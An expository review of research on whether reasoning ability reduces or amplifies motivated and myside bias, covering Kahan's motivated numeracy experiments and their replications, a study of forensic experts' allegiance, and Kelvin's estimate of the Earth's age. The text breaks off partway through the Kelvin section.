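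The second experiment partly addressed this by supplying evidence. Participants read about an event and several possible explanations, one of them a conspiracy, and over three rounds they received evidence for either the conspiracy or a different explanation. When the evidence supported a different explanation, people who described themselves as rational thinkers were less likely than others to believe in the conspiracy. When it supported the conspiracy, they were no more or less likely than others to believe in it, so they weren't just sceptical of all conspiracies. But if they followed the evidence better in both directions, we would expect them to have been more likely than others to believe in the conspiracy when the evidence supported it.

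Imhoff and Bertlich predict that the correlation between reflection and conspiracy belief will be weaker, or even reversed, in countries where officials make many decisions in secret. If they are right, the correlation of −0.19 partly reflects how often conspiracy theories are false in the places where researchers have asked about them.

### The wish to be rational

Ability may also make more difference in people who want to use it. In 2018 the psychologists Tomas Ståhl and Jan-Willem van Prooijen found that analytical thinkers were less likely to believe in conspiracies and paranormal events, mainly if they also thought it important to base their beliefs on logic and evidence.

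All the beliefs in that research were unfounded, so general scepticism could explain the results. Yilmaz and Ståhl (2025), in *Pro‐Science Beliefs*, therefore also asked about well-supported scientific claims. In their first study, of 470 Americans, analytical thinking was associated with acceptance of science among people who strongly valued being rational, but not among those who valued it weakly. The pattern for doubting alternative medicine was similar.

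This evidence is limited. The combination of ability and motive explained less than one percent of the differences in science beliefs, and that result did not replicate in a second study of 512 people. The result for alternative medicine did replicate, and both results held when Yilmaz and Ståhl pooled the two studies. Liberals scored much higher on the science questions, so the questions may have measured political allegiance as much as respect for evidence.

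Among conservatives in the first study who put little value on being rational, the better analytical thinkers were less likely to accept the science, whereas the opposite was true among those who valued it highly. This is weak evidence that ability can make beliefs worse, because it comes from a follow-up analysis of the result that failed to recur. Yilmaz and Ståhl describe a growing consensus that analytical thinking usually improves people's beliefs about such subjects, or at least doesn't make them more biased.

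### Myside bias

The evidence that ability doesn't help is strongest for myside bias, or partiality to one's own opinion. Stanovich and West told participants about a car that was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in another car in a crash. One group read that the car was German and that American officials were considering a ban, which about 78 percent favoured. The other group read that it was the Ford Explorer, an American car, and that German officials were considering a ban, which only 51 percent favoured. Both groups read the same figures on the danger, which were real figures for the Explorer.

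Participants with above-average intelligence for the group showed as large a gap as the rest. Some of the gap might reflect what Americans already knew about a familiar car rather than loyalty to it. Even so, better reasoners should have corrected for the double standard if they had noticed it, but it was hard to notice because each participant saw only one version of the story.

Toplak and Stanovich asked people to write down arguments for and against a proposal, such as making university students pay the full cost of their education. People wrote more arguments for their own side, and the size of this imbalance was unrelated to their cognitive ability. In the 1980s, the education researcher David Perkins had found that more intelligent people thought of more arguments in total, but intelligence had much less to do with how many they thought of against their own position.

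In the calculation about the woman who wants to believe a claim, the effect of skill depended on whether it also made her fairer to the other side. Perkins's results suggest that ability improves people's search for arguments more than their fairness. But the results don't show how much weight people gave to the opposing arguments they thought of. An able person might write down only two objections but take them very seriously.

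Stanovich and West also looked at opinions that suit a person's own circumstances. Smokers, for example, were less likely than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. The researchers found 15 biases of this kind, and none was smaller among students with higher cognitive ability. *The Elusive Search for Individual Differences in Myside Thinking* (2022), a review of this research, concludes that neither ability nor an open-minded disposition reduces myside bias.

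Ability does help people set their opinions aside when someone tells them to. In one type of test, the instructions tell people to assume that the premises are true, however absurd they seem. One problem states that all things that are smoked are good for the health, and that cigarettes are smoked. People must say whether it follows that cigarettes are good for the health, which it does. More intelligent people do better on such problems. Stanovich and his colleagues think the instruction makes the difference, because it tells people that there is something to correct. Participants in the car experiment got no such instruction, and people seldom get one in everyday life.

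That explanation is plausible, and it fits the puzzle about Jack, Anne and George, which most people can solve once they know they need to consider both cases. But a logic problem differs from a question about cars or tuition fees in other ways. To isolate the instruction's effect, an experimenter would have to give everyone the same task and include the instruction for only some of them.

### Whether rationality is just intelligence

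*Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) tested whether rationality is the same thing as intelligence, in which case better intelligence tests would identify the people who avoid mistakes. The study tested 331 people aged 18 to 35 in Atlanta. About half had never been to college, so the group was more varied than most student samples.

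The participants took ten tests of reasoning, memory and attention, and four of rationality. One rationality test includes a problem about Linda, who sounds like a typical feminist activist. Participants must say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, which can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In another problem, a person drawn at random from a group of 996 women and 4 men is described in stereotypically male terms, and participants must say whether the person is probably a man or a woman.

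Burgoyne and colleagues then estimated a latent variable for each ability, which is whatever several tests have in common, without the random error in each one. The latent variables for rationality and general intelligence correlated at 0.54. In a random pair of people, the more intelligent one would also be the more rational about 68% of the time. A statistical model that treated rationality and intelligence as the same thing fitted the data significantly worse.

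Other researchers have reported similar or higher figures. Scores on the full test of rational thinking that Stanovich and his colleagues developed correlated at about 0.70 with a short test of cognitive ability. That is much higher than the 0.20 to 0.35 that Stanovich often quotes for single tasks, and it makes the idea that many brilliant people are irrational less convincing. A correlation of 0.70 still allows many individual exceptions.

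The finding that rationality is a separate ability also has weaknesses. On one of the four rationality tests, people who did better on everything else gave answers further from the correct one. One question, for example, was how likely a patient is to have skin cancer after a positive test, given that the disease is rare. The right answer was 67 percent, and people who ignored the rarity would say 99.5. Someone who had no idea and guessed 50 would be closer, which might explain the odd result. Burgoyne and colleagues left this test out when they estimated the latent variable. Scores on the remaining three tests were still correlated after allowing for general intelligence, but this might be partly because their questions had a similar format.

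Most of these problems are also designed so that an obvious answer is wrong. Glöckner and Jekel tested whether analytical thinkers do better on problems without this feature. Each of their 249 participants made 16 choices between gambles and 250 choices that required weighing several pieces of uncertain information. People with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test made more rational choices here as well. The same model of decision-making fitted high and low scorers best, so both groups seemed to think in the same way, though the high scorers seemed to do so more consistently.

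These findings do not contradict the research on myside bias, because Burgoyne and colleagues did not test for it. A person can be good at probability problems and still judge a German car more harshly than an American one.

### How a real correlation can disappear

When researchers find no relationship between ability and bias, there may be none, or their methods may have hidden it. A common problem is that unreliable tests make correlations look smaller than they are. Reliability measures how consistent a test's scores are, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the Atlanta data, the problems about men and women had a reliability of 0.46, and Raven's matrices, the test of geometric patterns, had a reliability of 0.81. The square root of the product of these two figures is 0.61, so the tests would show only about 61 percent of the true correlation. The observed correlation was 0.33, which implies a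 true correlation of about 0.54.

*The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023) reviewed 108 studies of how people differ in 41 biases. Of the 78 studies that used several questions to measure a bias, only 14 reported how reliable the scores were. The reported figures were mostly good, above 0.70. For example, a 14-item measure of the bias blind spot, the tendency to see oneself as less biased than other people, had a reliability of 0.86. But all the measures of myside bias in the review used a single question, so nobody could work out how reliable they were.

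Studying only students causes a similar problem. Universities select students partly for ability, so ability varies less among students than in the general population. Suppose ability and bias correlate at 0.30 in the general population, and ability varies only 60 percent as much among students. The correlation among students would be about 0.19. If the measure of bias also had a reliability of only 0.4, the observed correlation would be about 0.12, and researchers would need about 540 participants to have a good chance of detecting it.

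The design of the car experiment also makes it hard to tell whether bias varies with intelligence. Each person judged only one of the two cars, which psychologists call a between-subjects design, so no one has an individual bias score. The researchers could only compare the average gap between judgments of the two cars among more intelligent people with the same gap among less intelligent people, and such comparisons need very large samples. If one group's bias exceeded the other's by half the size of the overall bias, detecting that difference would take about 16 times as many people as detecting the overall bias.

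Researchers still have a good reason to show each person only one car. People who saw both would probably notice the comparison and try to be consistent, and the experiment would no longer measure what they do when nothing prompts them. Berthet and de Gardelle reply that showing people both versions doesn't always reduce a bias, and that participants often fail to guess what an experiment is about. They think showing both versions is better for studying differences between individuals.

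These objections weaken the claim that ability has no effect on myside bias, but they don't overturn it. A narrow range of ability and unreliable tests shrink a correlation without removing it, yet some of the myside studies found correlations near zero. Students with higher ability also do better on many other reasoning tasks, where a narrow range of ability should have hidden the relationship too. A better explanation may be that there is little consistent bias to measure. According to *The Elusive Search for Individual Differences in Myside Thinking*, a person who is very biased on one issue is often not very biased on another. If so, a person's bias depends largely on the opinion under discussion, and a test of general ability could hardly predict it.

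*Cognitive ability, but not cognitive reflection, predicts expressing greater political animosity* (Cassario, Vallabha and colleagues, 2024) uses data from two nationally representative surveys of 9,035 Americans. People with higher cognitive ability, measured by a vocabulary test, felt more hostile towards opposing political groups and warmer towards their own, especially if they were liberal. In a further sample of 3,498 people, cognitive reflection scores had no relationship with these feelings, even though cognitive reflection and cognitive ability usually correlate at about 0.5.

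Cassario and colleagues consider one explanation, which is that people with high cognitive ability know more about politics and so know better which groups oppose them. A person who doesn't know that a group campaigns against her views has no reason to dislike it. Disliking a group is also not a false belief, and someone can detest her opponents and still be right about what they propose.

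## Controlled experiments: whether skilled reasoners are more biased by what they want to believe

Surveys can't easily show whether able partisans disagree because they reason in a biased way or because they have read different things. In an experiment, a researcher can give everyone the same evidence and change only whether its conclusion is welcome. If ability makes people more biased, more able people should show a larger gap between how they treat welcome and unwelcome evidence.

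### The skin cream and the gun ban

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017). The researchers gave 1,111 American adults a small table of invented results and asked what it showed. One version described a trial of a new cream for skin rashes:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
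| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who didn't.

People who used the cream were less likely to get better: 223 out of 298 users improved (74.8 percent), compared with 107 out of 128 non-users (83.6 percent). Most people who see a table like this compare the 223 in the top left corner with just one other number. It is about three times the 75 beside it, so most users got better. It is also about twice the 107 below it, so more users than non-users got better. Both comparisons suggest that the cream works, but they are misleading because many more people used the cream than didn't.

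Someone who compares 223 with 75 makes the same mistake as a doctor who assumes a treatment works because most of her treated patients recover. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. Across the whole experiment, 59 percent of participants got it wrong, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

A second version swapped the two column headings, so the same numbers indicated that the cream helped. Two further versions replaced the cream with a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public. The rows were cities with and without the ban, and the columns were cities where crime had risen or fallen. In one version, the correct answer was that cities with the ban were more likely to see crime fall, and in the other that they were more likely to see it rise. All four versions required the same arithmetic, and each participant saw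 only one.

The researchers also measured numeracy, which is skill at understanding and using numbers, with nine short word problems. The average participant solved 3.7. They used questions about party and ideology to place each person on a scale from liberal Democrat to conservative Republican.

Kahan and colleagues wanted to compare two explanations of why the public argues about facts that scientists can investigate. The first, which they call the science comprehension thesis, is that people disagree because they understand evidence poorly and rely on quick impressions. If so, more numerate people should read the gun table more accurately whatever it shows, and numerate Democrats and Republicans should disagree less. The second is identity-protective cognition, a form of motivated reasoning that keeps people's beliefs in line with those of their group. If this is right, numerate people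 will use their skill only when it helps them defend their side's position, so numerate Democrats and Republicans should disagree more.

When the table was about skin cream, politics made no meaningful difference and numeracy helped a great deal. In the top half for numeracy, 48 percent of people answered correctly, and in the top tenth, 75 percent did. When the table was about guns, only 57 percent of the top tenth answered correctly.

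People's answers to the gun question also leaned towards their politics. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people who had solved three of the nine numeracy problems with people who had solved seven. Among those who had solved three, partisans whose side the correct answer favoured were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than partisans on the other side. The gap was 45 points among those who had solved seven. Polarization was therefore greater among the people better able to read the table, as the identity-protective explanation had predicted.

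The gap grew because numeracy helped people mainly when the correct answer suited them:

| Participant | Correct answer | Gain in accuracy from high numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrat | Ban goes with less crime (welcome) | 32 points (±20) |
| Conservative Republican | Ban goes with more crime (welcome) | 21 points (±16) |
| Liberal Democrat | Ban goes with more crime (unwelcome) | 11 points (±20) |
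| Conservative Republican | Ban goes with less crime (unwelcome) | 3 points (±16) |

None of these gains is negative. On a simple average of the four rows, a highly numerate partisan was about 17 points more likely than a less numerate one to read the gun table correctly. The podcaster Ezra Klein summed up Kahan's work with the line "The smarter the person is, the dumber politics can make them", which *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (Glüer-Pagin and Spectre, 2024) quotes as typical of how people have received it. The line is fair if it means that numerate people read the gun table less well than they read the skin-cream table, but wrong if it means that they read the gun table less well than other people did. So even taken at face value, the result supports only half of the stronger claim about ability. Numerate people were more biased, in the sense that their accuracy depended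 more on whether they would like the answer, but they did not end up further from the truth.

The estimate is also imprecise. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16 either way, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36. About 280 people saw each version of the table, so the top tenth would be only about 28 people across both parties.

### How skill could widen the gap

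Kahan and colleagues suggest that partisans first notice the answer that the shortcut gives, and look again only if it threatens their politics. Those who look again find the correct answer only if they are good with numbers. Suppose the shortcut leads to the conclusion that the gun ban raised crime, but the percentages show that the ban lowered it. A highly numerate liberal checks the figures, finds the flaw and answers correctly. A less numerate liberal also dislikes the first answer but can't work out what is wrong with it. A highly numerate conservative accepts the first answer and makes the same mistake as others who take the shortcut.

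When the correct answer suited their party, less numerate partisans did much worse than highly numerate ones. Kahan and colleagues point out that the two groups would have done equally well if people had simply ignored the table and ticked the answer their party would prefer, since knowing what one's party thinks about guns takes no arithmetic.

The philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre accept this account of the mechanism for the sake of argument but deny that it involves motivated reasoning. Kahan defines motivated reasoning as unconsciously adjusting the weight one gives to evidence to serve some goal other than truth. In the mechanism he describes, the liberal who looks again gives the figures the weight they deserve. The conservative who stops early gets a false impression because the table is hard to read, and he would have got the same impression if the table had been about a skin cream.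 Politics affected how much work each of them did. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre conclude that these people are motivated to reason, which is different from motivated reasoning, and that the result therefore gives little support to the identity-protective explanation.

Whether this counts as motivated reasoning depends largely on the definition. Under Kunda's broader account, in which wishes act mainly on the search for evidence, stopping as soon as the answer is pleasant clearly counts. A realistic example is a scientist who checks her code only when the results disappoint her. She never misreads a result on purpose, but the errors that survive in her work will mostly be in her favour. The philosophers' argument does show that the remedy may be easier than it seems. If able people misread unwelcome evidence because they stop thinking too soon, making them continue could be enough.

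### Why a person might protect her group's beliefs

According to Kahan and colleagues, wanting to agree with one's group can be sensible. Suppose a woman runs a shop in a town where nearly everyone rejects the idea that people are warming the climate. Her opinion, her vote and the car she drives are too insignificant to change the climate, so she loses nothing by being wrong about it. But if she tells her neighbours they are mistaken, she may lose their trust and some of their business. Sharing their belief benefits her by showing people whose side she is on, and Kahan and colleagues call this kind of good sense "expressive rationality".

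Kahan's argument resembles Caplan's argument about voters, except that a false belief earns the goodwill of other people and not just a pleasant feeling. Kahan's version gives a clearer reason to expect skilled reasoners to be more biased. An able shopkeeper needs her neighbours as much as anyone does, and she is better than they are at finding arguments for what they all believe.

If everybody behaves like this, the country takes longer to agree about dangers that affect everyone. Kahan and colleagues compare the result to the overuse of common land, since no individual can improve matters by thinking differently and anyone who tried would be worse off. They expect this to be rare, because very few factual questions become signs of group membership. Americans have not split along party lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections or whether mobile phones give off harmful radiation.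 On questions like these, Kahan and colleagues expect better reasoners to be better informed.

The argument works only for beliefs that don't harm the person who holds them. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre give the counterexample of COVID-19 vaccines, which some conservative groups in the United States came to distrust as a matter of identity. Many people declined the vaccine when refusing it could kill them, and their neighbours' approval was hardly worth that risk. People may therefore protect their group's beliefs even when doing so isn't in their interest.

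The experiment also doesn't quite fit the argument that people defend their group's beliefs to avoid social penalties, because participants answered an online survey about an imaginary study and no friend or customer would learn their answers. To explain those answers, Kahan and colleagues have to assume that people defend their group's beliefs by habit, without weighing the social consequences each time. That is plausible, but the social penalties would then explain only how the habit formed, and nobody observed them in the experiment.

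### Attempts to repeat the result

Kahan and colleagues first posted their paper in September 2013, and other researchers soon tried to repeat its experiment. People use the phrase "motivated numeracy" for two different findings, which has caused some confusion. One is that people read a table more accurately when the correct answer suits their politics. The other is that this bias is larger among more numerate people. Only the second bears on whether ability makes bias worse.

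In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020), 746 participants, most of them British, read about either the skin cream or a strict immigration policy that might make recent immigrants more or less radical. The researchers say in their summary that they reproduced the motivated numeracy effect, but they reproduced only the political bias. Egalitarian participants, for example, did worse when the table showed that the strict policy worked. The researchers found no sign that numeracy changed the size of this bias (p = 0.72 on one measure of politics and 0.87 on another).

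This is a weak test, however. Connor and colleagues ran out of money before recruiting the 1,600 people they had planned. The average participant solved 5.4 of the seven numeracy problems, which left little room to distinguish people who were very good with numbers from those who were fairly good. Participants also had to research the topic for ten minutes first, which may have changed how they approached the table.

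*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Emil Persson and colleagues, was a much larger attempt, with 3,000 participants. Preregistering a study means publishing its plan in advance, so that the researchers can't choose their analysis after seeing which one gives an interesting answer. Persson and colleagues found no general tendency for numeracy to increase political bias, though later reviewers have classed their results as mixed rather than as a clear failure to replicate.

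The clearest independent replication came from Australia, in an experiment published online in 2019. Nurse and Grant gave 504 people a table about climate change instead of guns and found, as Kahan had, that the most numerate people were the most polarized. Kahan and Peters also reported in 2017 that they had replicated their own experiment with 1,596 participants. They argued that other replications had failed because they used small groups of people who happened to be available online. People who take surveys for small payments may differ from typical citizens in their politics, their skill with numbers and their practice at trick questions. Kahan and Peters said that finding the effect requires a large sample that represents the American public.

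Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tried to answer this objection. They recruited 2,355 people, about twice as many as in the original experiment, from a survey panel drawn from randomly selected American households. Before they began, they asked one of the original researchers whether this panel would be representative enough, and the researcher agreed that it would. They preregistered the study and used the original numbers in the table.

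Each participant received one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. They gave their position on it, took a nine-question numeracy test, and then read about a study comparing cities with and without a relevant policy. As before, the correct answer was assigned at random.

People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, so politics did bias their answers. Numeracy also improved accuracy, by almost the same amount whether the correct answer was politically welcome (an estimated benefit of 0.111) or unwelcome (0.110). The interaction, which measures how much the effect of numeracy depends on whether the answer is welcome, was 0.002, with a p-value of 0.94. If numeracy made no difference to political bias, chance would produce an interaction at least this large 94 percent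 of the time.

For guns, the original topic, the pattern was the opposite of Kahan's. A welcome answer raised accuracy by 19 points among people in the lower half for numeracy, but by only 2 points among those in the upper half. That reversal could easily be chance (p = 0.089), and each of the five topics had only about 470 participants. Taxation was the only topic with a pattern like Kahan's, and that could also be chance (p = 0.069). With only one topic in each direction and neither result statistically reliable, the sensible reading is that there is no consistent effect.

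Stagnaro and colleagues list the Australian study as the only independent success, against six failures and three mixed results. Connor and colleagues had earlier also counted as successes two American projects that this list omits, so the tally depends somewhat on the reviewer. But the counts matter less than the quality of the tests. The experiment designed to meet the original researchers' objection is also among the largest, and its result is the most clearly negative. Kahan's result might still hold for some topics, countries or periods. American politics, for example, changed a good deal between 2013 and 2022. But it is no longer reasonable to cite the 2013 data as proof that numerate people are in general more biased.

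### Prior beliefs in place of identity

Even the bias that does replicate has more than one possible explanation. Most people who support gun control also believe that it reduces crime. If one of them misreads a table in which a gun ban is associated with more crime, she may be protecting her standing among fellow liberals. Or she may find the result surprising and assume she has misunderstood the table. A person with no interest in politics would make the same assumption about a table that seemed to show that umbrellas cause rain.

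Expectations may have affected accuracy in Kahan's own data. Whatever their politics or numeracy, participants were about 26 points better at reading the gun table when the correct answer was that the ban was associated with more crime. Nobody had predicted this, but Kahan and colleagues think many people on both sides may have expected a gun ban to fail. If so, expectations alone had as large an effect on accuracy as the political gap among less numerate partisans.

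In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) showed 1,500 Americans tables about lockdowns, face masks, vaccines and hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Donald Trump had promoted as a treatment for COVID-19. They collected the answers in the week before the 2020 presidential election, when these subjects sharply divided the parties. Yet Democrats and Republicans read the tables in much the same way, and greater numeracy did not widen the difference between them.

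Maguire and colleagues also included a question that they expected to be politically neutral, about whether a dry cough is more common in people with COVID-19 than in people with influenza. Each participant saw one of five COVID-19 tables, chosen at random. One version of the cough table showed that a dry cough was more common with COVID-19, and the other showed the opposite. Averaged over the two versions, 86 percent said that the table showed more coughing with COVID-19. When the correct answer matched what people had heard about the disease, 84 percent got the question right, although the same counts had misled most of Kahan's participants. The people who got it right had probably not done the arithmetic. No political group had a stake in the answer, so a strong expectation was enough to produce a large bias.

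In *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2021), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand tried to separate the effect of people's political identity from that of their prior beliefs about the facts of an issue. In three studies, they measured both and estimated the effect of each while holding the other constant. Political identity still affected how people judged evidence, but the effect was no larger among more sophisticated thinkers. The influence of prior factual beliefs did seem to grow with sophistication, fairly consistently.

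That finding would explain why Kahan's result appears in some samples and not in others. If skilled reasoners rely more on what they already believe, they will look politically biased only where people's beliefs closely match their party. This would also be a less worrying kind of bias, since even a perfect reasoner may discount a report that contradicts her other evidence. For example, someone who has read thirty good studies of gun control has reason to distrust a single table that contradicts them.

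Later evidence for this idea is mixed. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, gave the gun and skin-cream problems to 1,000 Americans. In their planned analysis, numeracy did not increase political bias. In an unplanned analysis, they replaced participants' politics with their opinions about the specific question, and found that numeracy helped people much more when the table matched what they already thought. The same was true of the skin cream, about which many participants had opinions. In this sample, politics correlated only weakly (0.24) with beliefs about guns and crime, so party was a poor predictor of what a participant expected to see.

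The analysis was unplanned, and there is another reason to be cautious about it. In two of the four versions, including the one where the cream reduced rashes, more numerate people were less accurate than others. Numeracy helped with both skin-cream tables in Kahan's experiment, and it is hard to see why it would make anyone worse at reading a table about a rash. Numerate people in this sample may have leaned towards answering "increase" for some unrelated reason, which could distort any comparison involving numeracy.

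Stagnaro and colleagues also measured prior beliefs and found no sign that numeracy changed the influence of those beliefs (p = 0.80). With both prior belief and political identity in the model, people were about 6 points more accurate when the correct answer matched their prior belief and about 8 points more accurate when it matched their political identity. So identity seems to have an effect beyond that of prior belief. But a questionnaire captures only part of what a person expects, and the unmeasured part may look like an effect of identity.

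Participants are asked what the table shows, not whether gun bans work. Someone with excellent reasons to believe that gun bans work should still be able to report that this table shows the opposite. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* that biased answers are irrational whatever their cause. Given the instructions, that is right, but some participants may have thought they were being asked whether gun bans work and given a reasonable answer to that question.

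Gustafsson and colleagues also argue that prior beliefs may themselves result from motivated reasoning, for example if people choose news that flatters their side. A ten-minute experiment can show that a belief influences how someone reads a table, but not whether she formed the belief by weighing evidence or by wanting it to be true.

### Too little thought in place of biased thought

In *Lazy, not biased* (2019), Pennycook and Rand proposed instead that people go wrong because they don't think hard enough. In two studies with 3,446 participants, people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test were better at telling false headlines from true ones, even when the headlines favoured their own party. If able people used their ability to defend their side, they should have been especially willing to believe false headlines that favoured it, but they weren't. In the larger set of headline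 data from Sultan and colleagues, analytical thinking was also associated with greater accuracy, although there was the small interaction of 0.16 between analytical thinking and party bias.

If the explanation is right, making evidence easier to understand should reduce bias. Gustafsson and colleagues tested this in two British experiments with about 1,000 people each. Their political table was about whether support for Islamic extremism rose or fell in German towns that relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms. They compared the participants who scored highest and lowest on a questionnaire on right-wing authoritarianism, which covers attitudes to tradition, authority, and law and order.

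Everyone saw the same table twice. In one experiment, the second showing came with a written explanation of how to work out the percentages, along with the results. Accuracy rose from 53 to 63 percent, but the bias fell only slightly. The researchers suspect that many people didn't read the explanation. In the other experiment, they simply printed the percentages in the table beside the counts:

| Group and table | Correct when the answer suited them | Correct when it didn't |
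|---|---|---|
| High authoritarianism, counts only | 64.1% | 31.1% |
| High authoritarianism, with percentages | 64.1% | 62.2% |
| Low authoritarianism, counts only | 65.8% | 46.9% |
| Low authoritarianism, with percentages | 86.8% | 73.5% |

Among the high scorers, the percentages did not improve accuracy when the answer was welcome but doubled it when the answer was unwelcome, shrinking the gap in accuracy from 33 points to 2. We would expect this from Kunda's account, since the percentages left them no respectable argument for the answer they wanted.

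Numeracy did not increase political bias in either experiment, but the topic affected accuracy more among highly numerate people. In the second experiment, they answered 85 percent of the skin-cream questions correctly and 75 percent of the political ones. Kahan had seen a similar drop among his most numerate participants. People with low numeracy scored 40 and 46 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Political topics may therefore lead highly numerate people to use less of their ability, while still leaving them far more accurate than people with low numeracy.

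The design has several weaknesses. The main analyses used only 323 and 317 people, because the researchers dropped everyone with middling scores on authoritarianism. No group saw the table twice without help, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or a second look. Simplifying the evidence also does not always reduce the bias. Gustafsson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that used easier numbers but left people to work out the proportions themselves. Accuracy improved, but the bias hardly shrank. The effect on bias seems to depend on whether a reader can see the answer without doing any calculation.

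Gustafsson and colleagues also describe a related experiment by Dieckmann and colleagues, in which people read a forecast that a law allowing concealed guns would prevent between 500 and 9,000 sexual assaults. Supporters of gun rights tended to think the higher figures were more likely, while people who viewed guns less favourably thought the lower ones were. When a follow-up study added a graph showing that the middle of the range was most likely, the disagreement shrank substantially but did not vanish.

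A small experiment suggests that able people can also correct themselves if something prompts them to keep reasoning. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found political bias, but it was no larger among highly numerate people. When participants had to consider competing interpretations of the data before answering, the highly numerate were more likely than others to choose the one that was correct but contradicted their beliefs. With only 55 participants, this result is suggestive at best. It fits Kahan's mechanism, which implies that the highly numerate conservative who stopped early could have read the table correctly if he had looked again.

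Lack of thought explains why people make mistakes, but not why their mistakes tend to favour their own side. A person who gives up on the arithmetic still has to choose an answer, and loyalty, expectation or a short cut that happens to please her can decide which one. So people can be both lazy and biased. The remaining disagreement is about what additional thinking does. Kahan's result implies that it mostly helps people find the answers they want, while most of the later experiments suggest that it helps them find the right answer, even when they don't want it.

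### Forensic experts and the side that pays them

All of these experiments are limited because researchers can't randomly assign people to a political party. Liberals and conservatives differ in their prior beliefs as well as their loyalties, and statistical adjustment can't fully separate the two. Researchers can, however, randomly assign professionals to clients, so that their loyalties don't depend on their prior beliefs.

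In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), the psychologist Daniel Murrie and his colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same case files on offenders. Some of the experts believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The researchers had staged the whole consultation, including a meeting with a lawyer who supposedly represented that side.

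The experts scored each offender on two widely used risk-assessment instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist requires the assessor to judge traits such as a lack of remorse, while the Static-99R relies mostly on facts in the record, such as the offender's age and previous convictions. Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than experts who thought the defence had, although both groups read the same files.

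The size of the difference varied with the case and the instrument. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, for one case scored on the Psychopathy Checklist. If we picked one expert at random from each side for that case, the prosecution's expert would give the higher score about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the side had no effect. The differences were smaller on the Static-99R, which requires less judgment from the assessor. As in the British result with the printed percentages, people had less room to favour a side when the answer required less interpretation.

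In real trials, a difference between the two sides' experts is weak evidence that allegiance affects judgment, because lawyers can look for experts whose opinions already suit them. This experiment assigned experts to sides at random, so the two groups should have started with similar views about offenders and risk. It is therefore better evidence of an allegiance effect than any comparison of Democrats with Republicans. The evidence is still imperfect, because meeting the lawyer may have given the experts information or changed what sort of offender they expected, as well as giving them a side.

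The experts also worked from paper files, whereas in practice they would often interview the offender, which might correct a biased impression or reinforce it. The differences between the groups were averages, so many individual experts may have been unaffected. And because the study compared the prosecution's experts with the defence's, it doesn't show which group's scores were more accurate.

The participants had professional qualifications and experience, and they knew that courts expect experts to be impartial, but the supposed client still influenced their scores. The experiment is good evidence that a motive can bias skilled judgment. It does not show whether greater ability makes the bias larger, because Murrie and colleagues did not test whether the more able experts were swayed more or less than the others.

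## Historical cases: Kelvin, Fisher and the Vietnam body count

Historical cases show how people of undoubted ability can stay wrong for years about questions that later evidence has settled. In an experiment, by contrast, people spend a few minutes on a question that matters little to them. Lord Kelvin relied on a false premise about the inside of the Earth. R. A. Fisher denied that anyone had shown that cigarettes cause lung cancer, and he was a smoker who took fees from the tobacco industry. In Vietnam, American officers' careers depended on the body count, which was used as a measure of progress in the war.

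### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, who later became Lord Kelvin, tried to calculate how long ago the Earth had solidified. Many geologists set no limit on the planet's age. Kelvin, who had helped found thermodynamics, thought there had to be one. Mines get hotter with depth, so heat must be flowing out of the Earth, and a planet can't lose heat forever.

Thomson's *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* treats the planet as solid rock that began at a single high temperature and has had a cold surface ever since. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) compares this to moving a roast turkey from the oven to a freezer. After five minutes only the outer centimetre has cooled, and after twenty minutes only the outer two centimetres have. As the cooled layer thickens, the temperature rises less steeply from the surface inwards.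 Someone could therefore work out how long the turkey had been in the freezer by measuring how steeply the temperature rose just under the skin.

For the Earth, the formula is:

t = T² / (πκG²)

Here t is the time since the Earth solidified, T is how much hotter the Earth was then than its surface is today, G is the rise in temperature per foot of depth, and κ is the thermal diffusivity, which measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. Kelvin took 7,000 °F for T, 1 °F per 50 feet for G, and 400 square feet a year for κ. T divided by G is 350,000 feet, which squared is 122.5 billion square feet. Dividing that by π times 400, or about 1,257, gives 97.5 million years. Kelvin rounded slightly differently and wrote 98 million.

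Kelvin knew that these inputs were rough. Measurements of G ranged from one degree in 15 feet to one degree in 110 feet, and he admitted that scientists were "very ignorant" about the effects of high temperatures on the properties of rock. He therefore gave a range of 20 to 400 million years for the Earth's age. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, 11 times his upper limit.

Kelvin's range allowed for errors in the numbers he put into the formula, but not for the possibility that the formula didn't fit the Earth. In *John Perry's Neglected Critique of Kelvin's Age for the Earth* (GSA Today, 2007), the geologists Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter repeated his calculation with modern values and got 24 to 96 million years, so better measurements would not have brought him closer to the Earth's true age.

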